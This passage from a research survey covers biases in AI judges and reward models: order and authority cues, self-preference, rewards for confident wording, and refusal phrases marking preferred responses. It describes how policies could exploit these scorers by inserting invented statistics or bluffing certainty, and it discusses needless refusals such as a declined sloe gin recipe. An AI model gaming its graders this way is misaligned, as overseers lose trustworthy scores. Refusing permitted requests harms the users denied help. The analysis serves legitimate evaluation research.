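| Qwen2-72B | 90.4 | 76.0 | 77.9 | 71.0 | 78.5 |

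The first column shows how often each judge reversed its verdict when nothing changed, which is the baseline for the other columns. GPT-4 Turbo reversed 18% of its verdicts when the order changed, but it reversed 14% when nothing changed, so most of its apparent order effect could be noise. The claimed majority clearly affected every judge. It affected Claude 3.5 most, although that model was the steadiest under the other three changes. The size of the claimed majority made little difference.

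ChatGPT changed many verdicts after the remark about pasta, although it had almost never chosen the distracting system in the earlier test. The two results are compatible if the remark sometimes made ChatGPT less likely to choose the answer in question, but the experiments also used different prompts and answers.

A real poll of careful readers would be evidence of quality, so a judge could reasonably give it some weight. The judges could not have detected that this statistic was invented. But anyone who can insert text into the prompt can make up a similar one, and a policy could learn to do so if doing so raised its scores.

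### Invented citations and credentials

Ye and colleagues had a language model invent a plausible book reference, with an author, year, title and page number, and insert it into one of the answers. The effect on the judges' verdicts was large for ChatGPT and moderate for GPT-4o and Qwen2. For GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5, it was too small to distinguish from chance in a test of only 150 pairs. Invented books and quotations swayed the judges more than invented web addresses. Chen and colleagues had already found in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) that fabricated citations could make judges less accurate.

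In the cases that Ye and colleagues examined, the judges' stated reasons for their preference included the citation. A citation that exists and supports the claim is a good reason, so the judges' error was failing to check it. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 to look for bias in a judging prompt, each identified the fake authority in 84% of cases. Both also identified the claimed majority in more than 90% of cases, even though that cue changed their own verdicts most often. A judge can evidently recognize a cue when asked to look for bias and still be influenced by it in an ordinary verdict.

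### How cues affect newer judges

These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the results cannot show whether order and irrelevant facts still sway current models. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested reported majorities and claims of authority more recently in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They had seven judges, including the 2025 models GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-14B, score single answers from 1 to 10. They added seven types of cue, each in a favorable and an unfavorable version, to answers to 4,500 questions.

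Unfavorable cues lowered the scores of all seven judges, by an average of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favorable cues raised them by an average of 0.02 to 0.24 points, excluding two types that lowered scores instead. Xu and colleagues give separate results for each cue only for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered its score by 1.56 points on average. A note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score, on all nine benchmarks. Attributing an answer to GPT-2 reduced its score by 0.38 points, while attributing it to GPT-4 made almost no difference. An inserted academic citation raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others, averaging close to zero.

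The older judges followed the reported majority, whereas this one mainly penalized bad reports. But Koo and colleagues put the statistic in the instructions for a comparison, while Xu and colleagues attached it to the answer, where praise may look like self-promotion.

Xu and colleagues also looked for the effect in the judge's activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They took pairs of inputs that differed only in the cue, kept those in which the cue had clearly changed the score, and calculated how the activations differed. From these differences they estimated a bias direction v for each cue. They then changed the activations h at one layer directly:

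h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength and sign of the change. With a positive α, an answer without any cue got a score like that of a biased one. With a negative α, the score of a biased answer returned nearly to its original level. Random directions of the same length had less than about a tenth of the effect, so the result does not come from disturbing the network in general. Directions for other types of cue worked too, but only about half as well, which suggests that the cues act through partly shared features.

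The experiment shows that moving activations along this direction is enough to change a score, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out other ways a cue could affect the score.

The same directions can help predict which judgments will go wrong. On three benchmarks not used to estimate the directions, a simple linear detector ranked a randomly chosen unfairly lowered score as more suspect than a randomly chosen fair one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. The detector needs access to the judge's internal states, which customers of a commercial model do not have.

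### The direction of the scoring scale

Other effects come from how developers set up the grading task. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers in scoring rubrics, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and left the criteria unchanged. A judge that follows the descriptions should change the number but not the grade. On a five-point scale, subtracting the reversed score from 6 makes it comparable with the original score.

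Judges do not always repeat their own scores even at settings meant to remove randomness, so Kim and colleagues compared two rates of exact agreement:

Δ = A_floor − A_flip.

A_floor is the agreement between two runs with the normal rubric, and A_flip is the agreement between a run with the normal rubric and a run with the rubric reversed. On a set of rated summaries, Google's Gemma-4-31B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had almost the same A_flip (80.8% and 81.9%), but Gemma had a higher A_floor (97.7%, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.4). Reversing the rubric therefore lowered agreement by about 17 percentage points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4.

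Of the 35 results from seven judges on five benchmarks, 34 were above zero, 25 of them clearly so after allowing for sampling error. Larger models were not reliably better. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had a larger deficit than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks. This effect therefore appears in recent judges, although for GPT-5.4 it was small on every benchmark except the one with a ten-point scale. Few developers would use a scale on which 1 is the best score, and some of the disagreement may come from confusion over the unusual format. Still, the results show that the number itself influences the grade, apart from the description attached to it.

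### Rules judged together and alone

How a judge applies a rule can also depend on the other rules in the prompt. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 exchanges between users and chatbots, along with 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The judges checked each rule once alone and once as part of the full set. Depending on the judge, the violation rate changed significantly for 65 to 79% of the rules, and in nearly all of these cases it fell with the full set.

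In one exchange, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violations when it saw all 57 rules. With all the rules shown, every judge was also more lenient on the rule that an AI system must stay within its agreed scope of autonomy. The judges included GPT-5.6 Luna, so the effect occurs in current models.

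Liao and colleagues also measured how often the verdict on a whole ruleset conflicted with the verdicts from checking each rule separately, counting the set as broken if any one rule was broken. Conflicts rose from 10–30% of exchanges with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of this increase may come from false alarms in the separate checks. If each check independently had a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, 44% of exchanges would have at least one false alarm across 57 checks. The change on individual rules does not have this problem, because it compares verdicts on the same rule.

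Neither comparison shows which verdict is correct. Many of the largest shifts involved rules about style, such as being concise or creative, which other rules can legitimately limit. In another exchange that Liao and colleagues published, a chatbot told a slightly drunk passenger to take the wheel from a much drunker driver. The open model GPT-OSS-120B judged this to be encouragement of illegal behavior when given only the rule about illegal behavior, and encouragement of safe behavior when given the full set of rules. Both readings are defensible, but if a rule is meant to be absolute, reading it more leniently alongside other rules is a failure. A strict item in a long rubric could be read too leniently in the same way.

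When the judges had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, three of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna, produced fewer conflicts, and two, including Claude Haiku 5.5, produced more. The overall verdicts almost always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts in the same reply, so the judges were combining their findings correctly, and the change came from how they read each rule.

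## Judges that favor text from their own model family

AI judges often score text that they or a closely related model wrote. A developer may use one model both to write training responses and to pick the best of them, and a leaderboard may rank the same model it uses as a judge. In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* raised the possibility that judges favor their own answers, which it called "self-enhancement bias". The finding was tentative, since a strong model's answers may win because they are better. Early results also conflicted: Koo and colleagues measured less self-preference in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, while *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported the opposite.

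### Recognition of a judge's own text

Panickssery and colleagues studied whether judges favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized articles from two news collections, and each model compared its summaries with those by the other models and by humans. In separate prompts, the researchers asked each model which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

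At least some of the self-preference was unjustified, because the self-preference scores of any two models added up to more than 1. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with a probability of 0.7, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's with a probability of 0.6, at least one is overrating its own work.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using pairs from 500 articles, which raised accuracy above 90%. Self-preference rose roughly in proportion to recognition, even on the collection not used in training. Judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those of the fine-tuned models, so better writing doesn't explain the rise.

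Fine-tuning models to change how well they recognize their own text, then measuring their preference for it, gives stronger evidence of causation than a correlation among unmodified models. But fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their comparisons generally, which moves both measures away from 0.5 and could produce part of the trend. As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies to compare length, vowel counts or readability, and these copies' scores fell on the same trend line. This is consistent with recognition causing preference, but also with a general effect of fine-tuning. The researchers describe their evidence for a causal link as initial.

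Changing the authorship labels tests this more directly. When the researchers swapped the labels on summaries from one news collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary labeled with its own name. The swap had no clear effect on the other collection or on Llama 2. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found, with ten recent judges, that authorship labels change the scores of identical text. But hiding the labels is not much of a remedy. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, revealing who wrote each answer reduced self-preference by about 8%.

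### Preference for probable text

A judge could also favor its own text without recognizing it, simply because it finds the text easy to predict. The usual measure of this is perplexity,

PPL(y) = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ) ),

where T is the number of tokens and p(yₜ) is the probability the model gives to each token after reading everything before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Models usually assign low perplexity to their own answers.

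Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation on Chatbot Arena conversations with human votes. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and the voters preferred the first answer. Four of the six judges tested favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than the voters did. For most judges, the pattern was similar whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, so authorship seemed to add little to the preference. They could not test GPT-4, which showed the most self-preference in the study, because its perplexity values were not available.

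Later evidence suggests that perplexity only partly explains self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference in the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to each judge, using a ratio where 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, but only 1.03 on a medical one. On the coding benchmark, it was 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own and lower for the rest.

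The two explanations may overlap, because a judge could recognize its own text by how predictable it is. In that case, an experiment that holds perplexity constant would also make it harder for the judge to recognize its own text.

### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

Neither explanation is needed if the judge's own answers are better. Wataoka and colleagues tried to account for quality by comparing judges with human voters. GPT-4 agreed with the voters on 94.5% of the pairs in which they preferred its answer, but on only 42.5% of the pairs in which they preferred the other model's. The researchers report the difference, 0.52, as GPT-4's self-preference.

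Voting errors could produce such a gap even if the judge is unbiased. Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 95% of pairs and voters pick the worse answer 10% of the time. They then vote against GPT-4 in 14% of pairs, and about two thirds of those votes are mistakes. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 32% of the votes against it, and the difference would be measured as a bias of 0.67.

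Questions with checkable answers avoid this problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on math problems, factual questions and programming tasks. They used the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct to calculate two rates:

- deserved share = correct votes for itself / all votes for itself
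- undeserved rate = votes for its own wrong answer / all pairs in which its own answer was wrong

A judge's votes for its own answers can be mostly correct even if it usually prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong. Suppose a judge's answer is the correct one in 90 of 100 pairs, and it votes for itself in 88 of those and in 8 of the other 10. Then 92% of its votes for itself are correct, but it also votes for itself in 80% of the pairs where its answer is wrong.

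Models that answered more questions correctly were generally better judges, but on math and factual questions they also tended to prefer their own answers more often when those answers were wrong. For Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest judges, 97% of the votes for itself on math were deserved, but when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time.

This doesn't yet prove favoritism, because a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognize the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the correct answer as its opponent, and calculated

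excess = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer).

On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%. That was 19 percentage points more than it would have given the control, another model's wrong answers (about 43%). On math, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 33%, slightly less than the control. Across 37,448 comparisons from repeats of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. This excess was often largest in the bigger models.

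The repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment reversed the result, with GPT-4 less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models'. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. If GPT-5 favors text from its own family, the GPT-4 summaries it rejected may have been unusually poor, which would hide self-preference in GPT-4. The control also cannot show whether a judge favors its own text because it recognizes it or because the text has low perplexity, since another model's wrong answer is usually also less predictable to the judge.

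Chen and colleagues found that judges favored their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found that this benefit was inconsistent with the control in place, and that some Qwen models showed more self-preference after reasoning.

### Self-preference in 20 models

Many requests have no checkable answer, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used outside quality scores instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the answers of 20 other models to 100 everyday requests on a ten-point scale. Two answers counted as equal if their average ratings differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders. Its self-preference is

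β = ρ_own − ρ_others,

where ρ_own is how often it picked its own answer in both orders. For ρ_others, the researchers took pairs of answers by other models, designated one of the two in advance, and counted how often the judge picked it in both orders. This subtraction allows for judges that change their verdict with the order. The last column of the table shows how often each judge picked the better of two answers whose ratings differed by at least 2.5 points.

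| Judge | Own answer picked | Baseline | Self-preference (points) | Clear cases judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

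Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. A model's accuracy as a judge did not predict whether it favored itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 and the older DeepSeek-V3-0324 were equally accurate on the clear cases, but their self-preference scores were 22.6 and 2.4 points. Yang and colleagues sometimes suggest that stronger models are more biased, but their data show no clear relationship. A score near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B scored almost zero because it hardly ever picked the same answer after the order of the two answers was swapped.

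The weak point is the definition of equal quality, which relies on two outside judges. Their ratings agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66). If both judges underrate a certain style, a model that writes in that style and rates it accurately will appear to favor itself. Three human experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with the automatic classification on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs.

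Other recent studies report different results. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, raw scores suggested that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 favored their own text and that Grok 4.3 undervalued its own. The apparent self-preference was no longer significant after controlling for quality and for how severely each judge scores. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them. The size and even the direction of self-preference seem to depend on the task and the standard of quality, so a figure from one study is a poor guide to how the same judge will behave elsewhere.

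Judges may favor their own text less when they assess one criterion at a time. Yang and colleagues had four models with strong self-preference choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the models' self-preference by 31.5% on average.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor a model that was trained on the judge's own text. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a form of contamination, in which the tested model picks up the judge's preferences from its training data. It can arise when the judge generated that data, when the judge and the generator belong to the same model family, or when one was derived from the other.

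In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller "student" models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another. Suppose GPT-4o prefers the GPT-4o-trained student in 60% of comparisons with the Gemini-trained one, and Gemini prefers the same student in 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's 60% is 20% higher than that. If Gemini's preference for its own student is also 20% above average, the leakage score, which is the mean of the two percentages, is 20%.

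| Judges compared | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large effects involve Gemini. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so a value near zero could mean that GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 judge text similarly, even if both are biased. Leakage grew with the share of synthetic text in the training data. It was greatest in the smallest student models, perhaps because they mainly learned repeated features such as format. Li and colleagues also found that judges had difficulty recognizing their students' text, which suggests that leakage depends more on shared style than on recognition.

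### Favoritism within model families

Family favoritism is easy to confuse with a real difference in quality. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) with judges that never saw their own output. Only the Qwen judge looks biased when each judge's support for its own family is compared with its support for the others. It gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, 16 points more than it gave the other families on average. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, slightly less than it gave the others.

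But Qwen's answers were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so it is better to compare how different judges rate the same answers. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4% support and Yi's 42.1%, and in both cases the family's own judge gave 7.6 points more. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Controlling for human judgments of quality did not reduce the effect, although the human raters often disagreed with each other.

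These effects are small compared with the largest in Yang and colleagues' study, but they could still change a close ranking. The average gain of 6.7 points was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in a top-ten list from AlpacaEval. This is one reason to use a jury of judges from several model families.

Predictability also appears to play a large part in this bias. Judges gave each token of a same-family answer an average probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for other answers. Adding this probability to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues caution that this does not establish a cause. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* also found favoritism within families, about as strong as judges' favoritism toward their own answers, and *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of it among Qwen-based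 judges of text about images.

A classifier reward model may also keep a preference for the style of the language model it was built from. Panickssery and colleagues warn that this would weaken oversight, because a reward model would give higher scores to policies similar to itself. They did not test any reward models, but Fein and colleagues (2026) found that reward models are sensitive to the style of particular language models.

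## Confident tone, hedging, refusals and disclaimers

Chatbots trained on human feedback tend to sound more certain than their accuracy justifies. An early explanation was that this training concentrates a model's output probabilities on fewer answers. Research from 2023 and 2024 added a simpler explanation, that human raters and reward models give higher scores to text that sounds certain. Apologies and safety warnings also affect scores, but there the risk is that the model becomes too cautious.

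### Assertive wording and human ratings

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of each text from 1 to 5, a second marked its errors, and a third rated how assertive it was. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

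The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive text. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing for, so their own checks were not fully impartial, but that alone seems unlikely to have reversed the result.

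Quality ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Raters may have been rewarding tone, or good answers may simply sound more assured. Raters have a reason to rely on tone, because checking a fact takes effort, and the crowdworkers agreed with one another much less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether a response was a refusal (0.94).

Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality rating. They call this preliminary evidence that such training raises assertiveness faster than quality, but the two models differ in many other ways.

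### How reward models treat certainty

Zhou and colleagues reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) that reward models give lower scores to expressions of uncertainty. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of stated confidence by adding a line such as "Confidence: 9" to fixed answers from RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs. They drew the numbers at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, so they carried no information about the answer.

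Two scorers, the classifier reward model ArmoRM and the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO, were given two copies of the same answer, one with an added line expressing high confidence and the other with a line expressing low confidence. Both scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the benchmark marks the answer as preferred or rejected. This is evidence of bias only for the rejected answers, since a scorer that recognizes a good answer should favor a confident statement of it. When the preferred answer had the low-confidence line and the rejected answer had the high-confidence line, the scorers rated the rejected answer higher much more often than they had without the added lines.

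As a standard for how certainty should affect the score, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose an ordering for any reward model that is capable of judging the question:

r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct).

Hedging makes a correct answer less useful, but it reduces the harm of a wrong one by giving the reader a reason to check it. A correct answer should score higher than a wrong one regardless of how either is phrased.

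They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions. The table shows the results for MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The last two columns compare the hedged and unhedged versions of the correct answer, first on questions where the reward model ranked the unhedged answers correctly and then on questions where it did not.

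| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Hedged correct beats direct wrong | Direct correct beats hedged correct, model right | Direct correct beats hedged correct, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.6% | 46.0% | 64.1% | 48.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.9% | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 55.6% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 56.8% | 95.8% | 82.3% |
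| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 46.3% | 99.7% | 98.6% |

A scorer that follows the ordering should be above 50% in the first column, but no model is. Across all four sets of questions, only one of the 20 results is above 50%. Hedging the correct answer also lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The Skywork models are recent and score well on benchmarks, but they penalize hedging more than the much older DeBERTa model. Their preference for a direct answer hardly depends on whether they can judge the question, so the penalty for the hedging phrase is nearly fixed.

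Fein and colleagues got different results when they instead added a label of low, medium or high confidence. They measured whether a reward model preferred a higher label on questions that it judged correctly. The correlation ranged from about zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, the model that almost never accepted a hedge on a wrong MMLU answer. A reward model's response to a confidence label is evidently a poor predictor of its response to a hedge in ordinary words.

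### Why bluffing pays

Suppose a policy has a guess that is correct with probability p, and can state it directly or with a hedge. The hedge raises its expected score only if

(1 − p) × [r(wrong, hedged) − r(wrong, direct)] > p × [r(correct, direct) − r(correct, hedged)].

A scorer that follows the ordering might give 4 points to a correct direct answer, 3 to a correct hedged one, 1 to a wrong hedged one and 0 to a wrong direct one. Hedging then earns more points on average whenever p, the probability that the answer is correct, is below 0.5. If p is 0.3, a direct answer earns an average of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points and a hedged one earns 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6.

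If the scorer now deducts 2 points for any hedge, hedged answers get 1 point when correct and −1 when wrong. Hedging the 30% guess then earns an average of −0.4 points, while stating it directly still earns 1.2. The left side of the inequality is now negative, so hedging doesn't raise the expected score at any value of p, even for a guess that is almost certainly wrong.

This scorer still ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, so a benchmark that only pairs correct answers with wrong ones would give it a perfect result, even though it rewards bluffing. Training can also magnify a small difference in score. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the one-point gap between the two wrong answers multiplies the odds of stating the error directly by e², or about 7, at the optimum.

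### PPO-M and PPO-C

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies that need no answer key. PPO-M corrects the reward model before reinforcement learning starts. The researchers take existing preference pairs in which one response is clearly better, and add an instruction to the prompt that asks for a confidence score. They then make two copies of each response, one with a random high score and one with a random low score. Finally, they continue training the finished reward model with the loss

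−log σ( R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low) ) − log σ( R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high) ).

The first term trains the reward model to score chosen responses higher when they state high confidence, and the second trains it to score rejected responses higher when they state low confidence. Neither term compares a chosen response with a rejected one, so the model's ability to rank them has to come from its earlier training. The correction barely changed its rankings of answers without confidence scores. PPO-M treats the raters' preference as a stand-in for correctness, so if raters preferred a wrong answer because it sounded assured, the reward model learns to score that answer higher when it states high confidence.

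PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its output. When the policy gives an answer with a confidence score, the procedure removes the score and has the reward model rate the answer by itself, which gives r̂. It also keeps a running average Δ of such ratings, updated after each batch as 0.1 × the batch average + 0.9 × the old Δ. An answer rated above Δ counts as good and one rated below it as poor. With the stated confidence s rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the policy receives

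r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5).

Suppose Δ is 1. A good answer with r̂ = 2 gets a reward of 2.8 if the policy states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.2 if it states 0.1. A poor answer with r̂ = 0 gets −0.8 at 0.9 confidence and 0.8 at 0.1. An unbiased scorer should rank these four cases in the same order.

The formula simplifies to r = Δ + 2s(r̂ − Δ), so stated confidence, s, works like the stake in a bet that the answer is above average. The expected reward is linear in s, so the best policy always states either full confidence or none, and gains nothing by reporting 70% when it has a 70% chance of being right. Comparing scores with Δ is also a problem, because reward scores have no common zero across prompts. If a reward model gives low scores to all answers on some topic, PPO-C trains the policy to state low confidence even in its good answers there.

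The next table shows results for Llama-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without reasoning first. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. AUC is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that stated confidence is no better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

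| Training | Calibration error | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.208 | 0.589 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% |
| PPO with confidence questions | 0.222 | 0.511 | 77.5% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% |

The third row comes from a control experiment in which some training prompts asked for a confidence score but the reward model was uncorrected. Calibration was worse than under ordinary PPO, and the AUC fell almost to 0.5. One would expect this if the policy had learned to claim high confidence whatever its answer, and it is the most direct evidence here that a policy exploits this bias.

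Ordinary PPO did not worsen calibration error in this test. With direct answers, it lowered this model's error on four of six datasets, and accuracy rose on all four. Higher accuracy alone improves the calibration of a model that always expresses high confidence.

Both remedies reduced the calibration error, but compared with ordinary PPO, the AUC was almost unchanged under PPO-C and slightly lower under PPO-M. On other datasets, it rose in some cases and fell in others. A model that is right 77% of the time and always states 77% confidence has no calibration error, but its stated confidence doesn't help readers find its mistakes. PPO-C seems mostly to have lowered the model's overall confidence, and even that was hard when the model was usually wrong. On school math problems answered without any working, accuracy was about 10%, and PPO-C cut the calibration error only from 0.88 to 0.80.

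The remedies had little effect on general quality. On MT-Bench, Llama-3-8B scored 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M loss to DPO and reported better calibration with no drop in accuracy.

### Refusals in ratings and preference data

A refusal is an extreme form of caution, and telling a model to sound unsure can also make it refuse more often. When Hosking and colleagues gave models this instruction, the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%.

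People dislike having reasonable requests refused. Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error and then estimated how much each kind lowered the overall rating given by other crowdworkers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, with Chatbot Arena's voters. The judges rated refusals more favorably than the voters did when the chatbot cited ethical concerns, but not when it cited a technical limit, such as a lack of current data. The voters are a questionable standard for ethical refusals, because someone who asks for help with something harmful may vote against a refusal that was right. The gap therefore can't show how many of those refusals were justified.

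Refusal wording is also a strong marker of the preferred answer in RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had GPT-4o propose recurring surface patterns in a dataset and write each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text. They looked for patterns associated with the preferred or rejected response in one part of the data and kept those whose association held in another part.

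In the safety subset, 61 patterns passed, and the table shows some of them. The odds ratio is the odds that a response with the pattern has the label in the second column, divided by the odds that a response without the pattern has that label.

| Pattern | Marks the response as | Odds ratio | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt about personal information and a refusal phrase in the response | preferred | 161 | 100% |
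| Apologetic words such as "sorry" | preferred | 25.5 | 89% |
| Apology or refusal phrase at the start | preferred | 15.6 | 78% |
| Words such as "cannot" or "unable" | preferred | 10.2 | 67% |
| Numbers in the response | rejected | 2.38 | 82% |

Responses with words such as "cannot" were preferred 67% of the time, or odds of about 2 to 1. The odds ratio of 10.2 implies that the odds without such words were about 1 to 5. The highest odds ratio, 161, is less precise than it looks because odds ratios become very unstable when a pattern has almost no exceptions. It also applies only to refusals on prompts about personal information. The ratio for apologetic words alone is 25.5.

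### When refusal wording stands in for safety

If the preferred response to nearly every dangerous prompt in the training data is an apologetic refusal, a reward model can fit the labels either by learning to recognize when helping would do harm or by adding points for words like "sorry" and "cannot". Both rules rank the dangerous pairs correctly, so the training loss does not favor the first.

The two rules disagree on harmless requests. Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program, and a full answer deserves 3 points and a refusal 1. If apologetic wording adds 2.5 points, the refusal scores 3.5 and the full answer 3, so a policy trained on these scores learns to refuse.

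Preference data for ordinary requests work against this, because people rate needless refusals very poorly. A reward model trained on both kinds of data probably learns to reward refusals only near certain topics or words. The pattern with the highest odds ratio is an example, since it combines a topic in the prompt with a refusal phrase in the response. If so, needless refusals should be most common on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Labels from AI judges may protect less against needless refusals, because the judges are lenient toward ethical refusals.

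Hosking and colleagues give an example of needless caution. When they asked Llama 2 for a recipe for sloe gin, a drink made by steeping berries in gin, it gave only a warning that making it might be illegal and that some recipes might contain toxic ingredients. With a hidden instruction to sound authoritative, it advised the user to consult a medical professional before drinking any alcohol and then started to give a recipe, so it already had the information when it gave only the warning. The example does not show what caused the caution, since Llama 2's training differed from that of the other models in many respects.

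### The case for rewarding refusals

The safety subset tests whether reward models prefer safe responses when a request is unsafe. For dangerous requests, developers want the models to prefer refusals, so refusal phrases will distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one in any good dataset of this kind.

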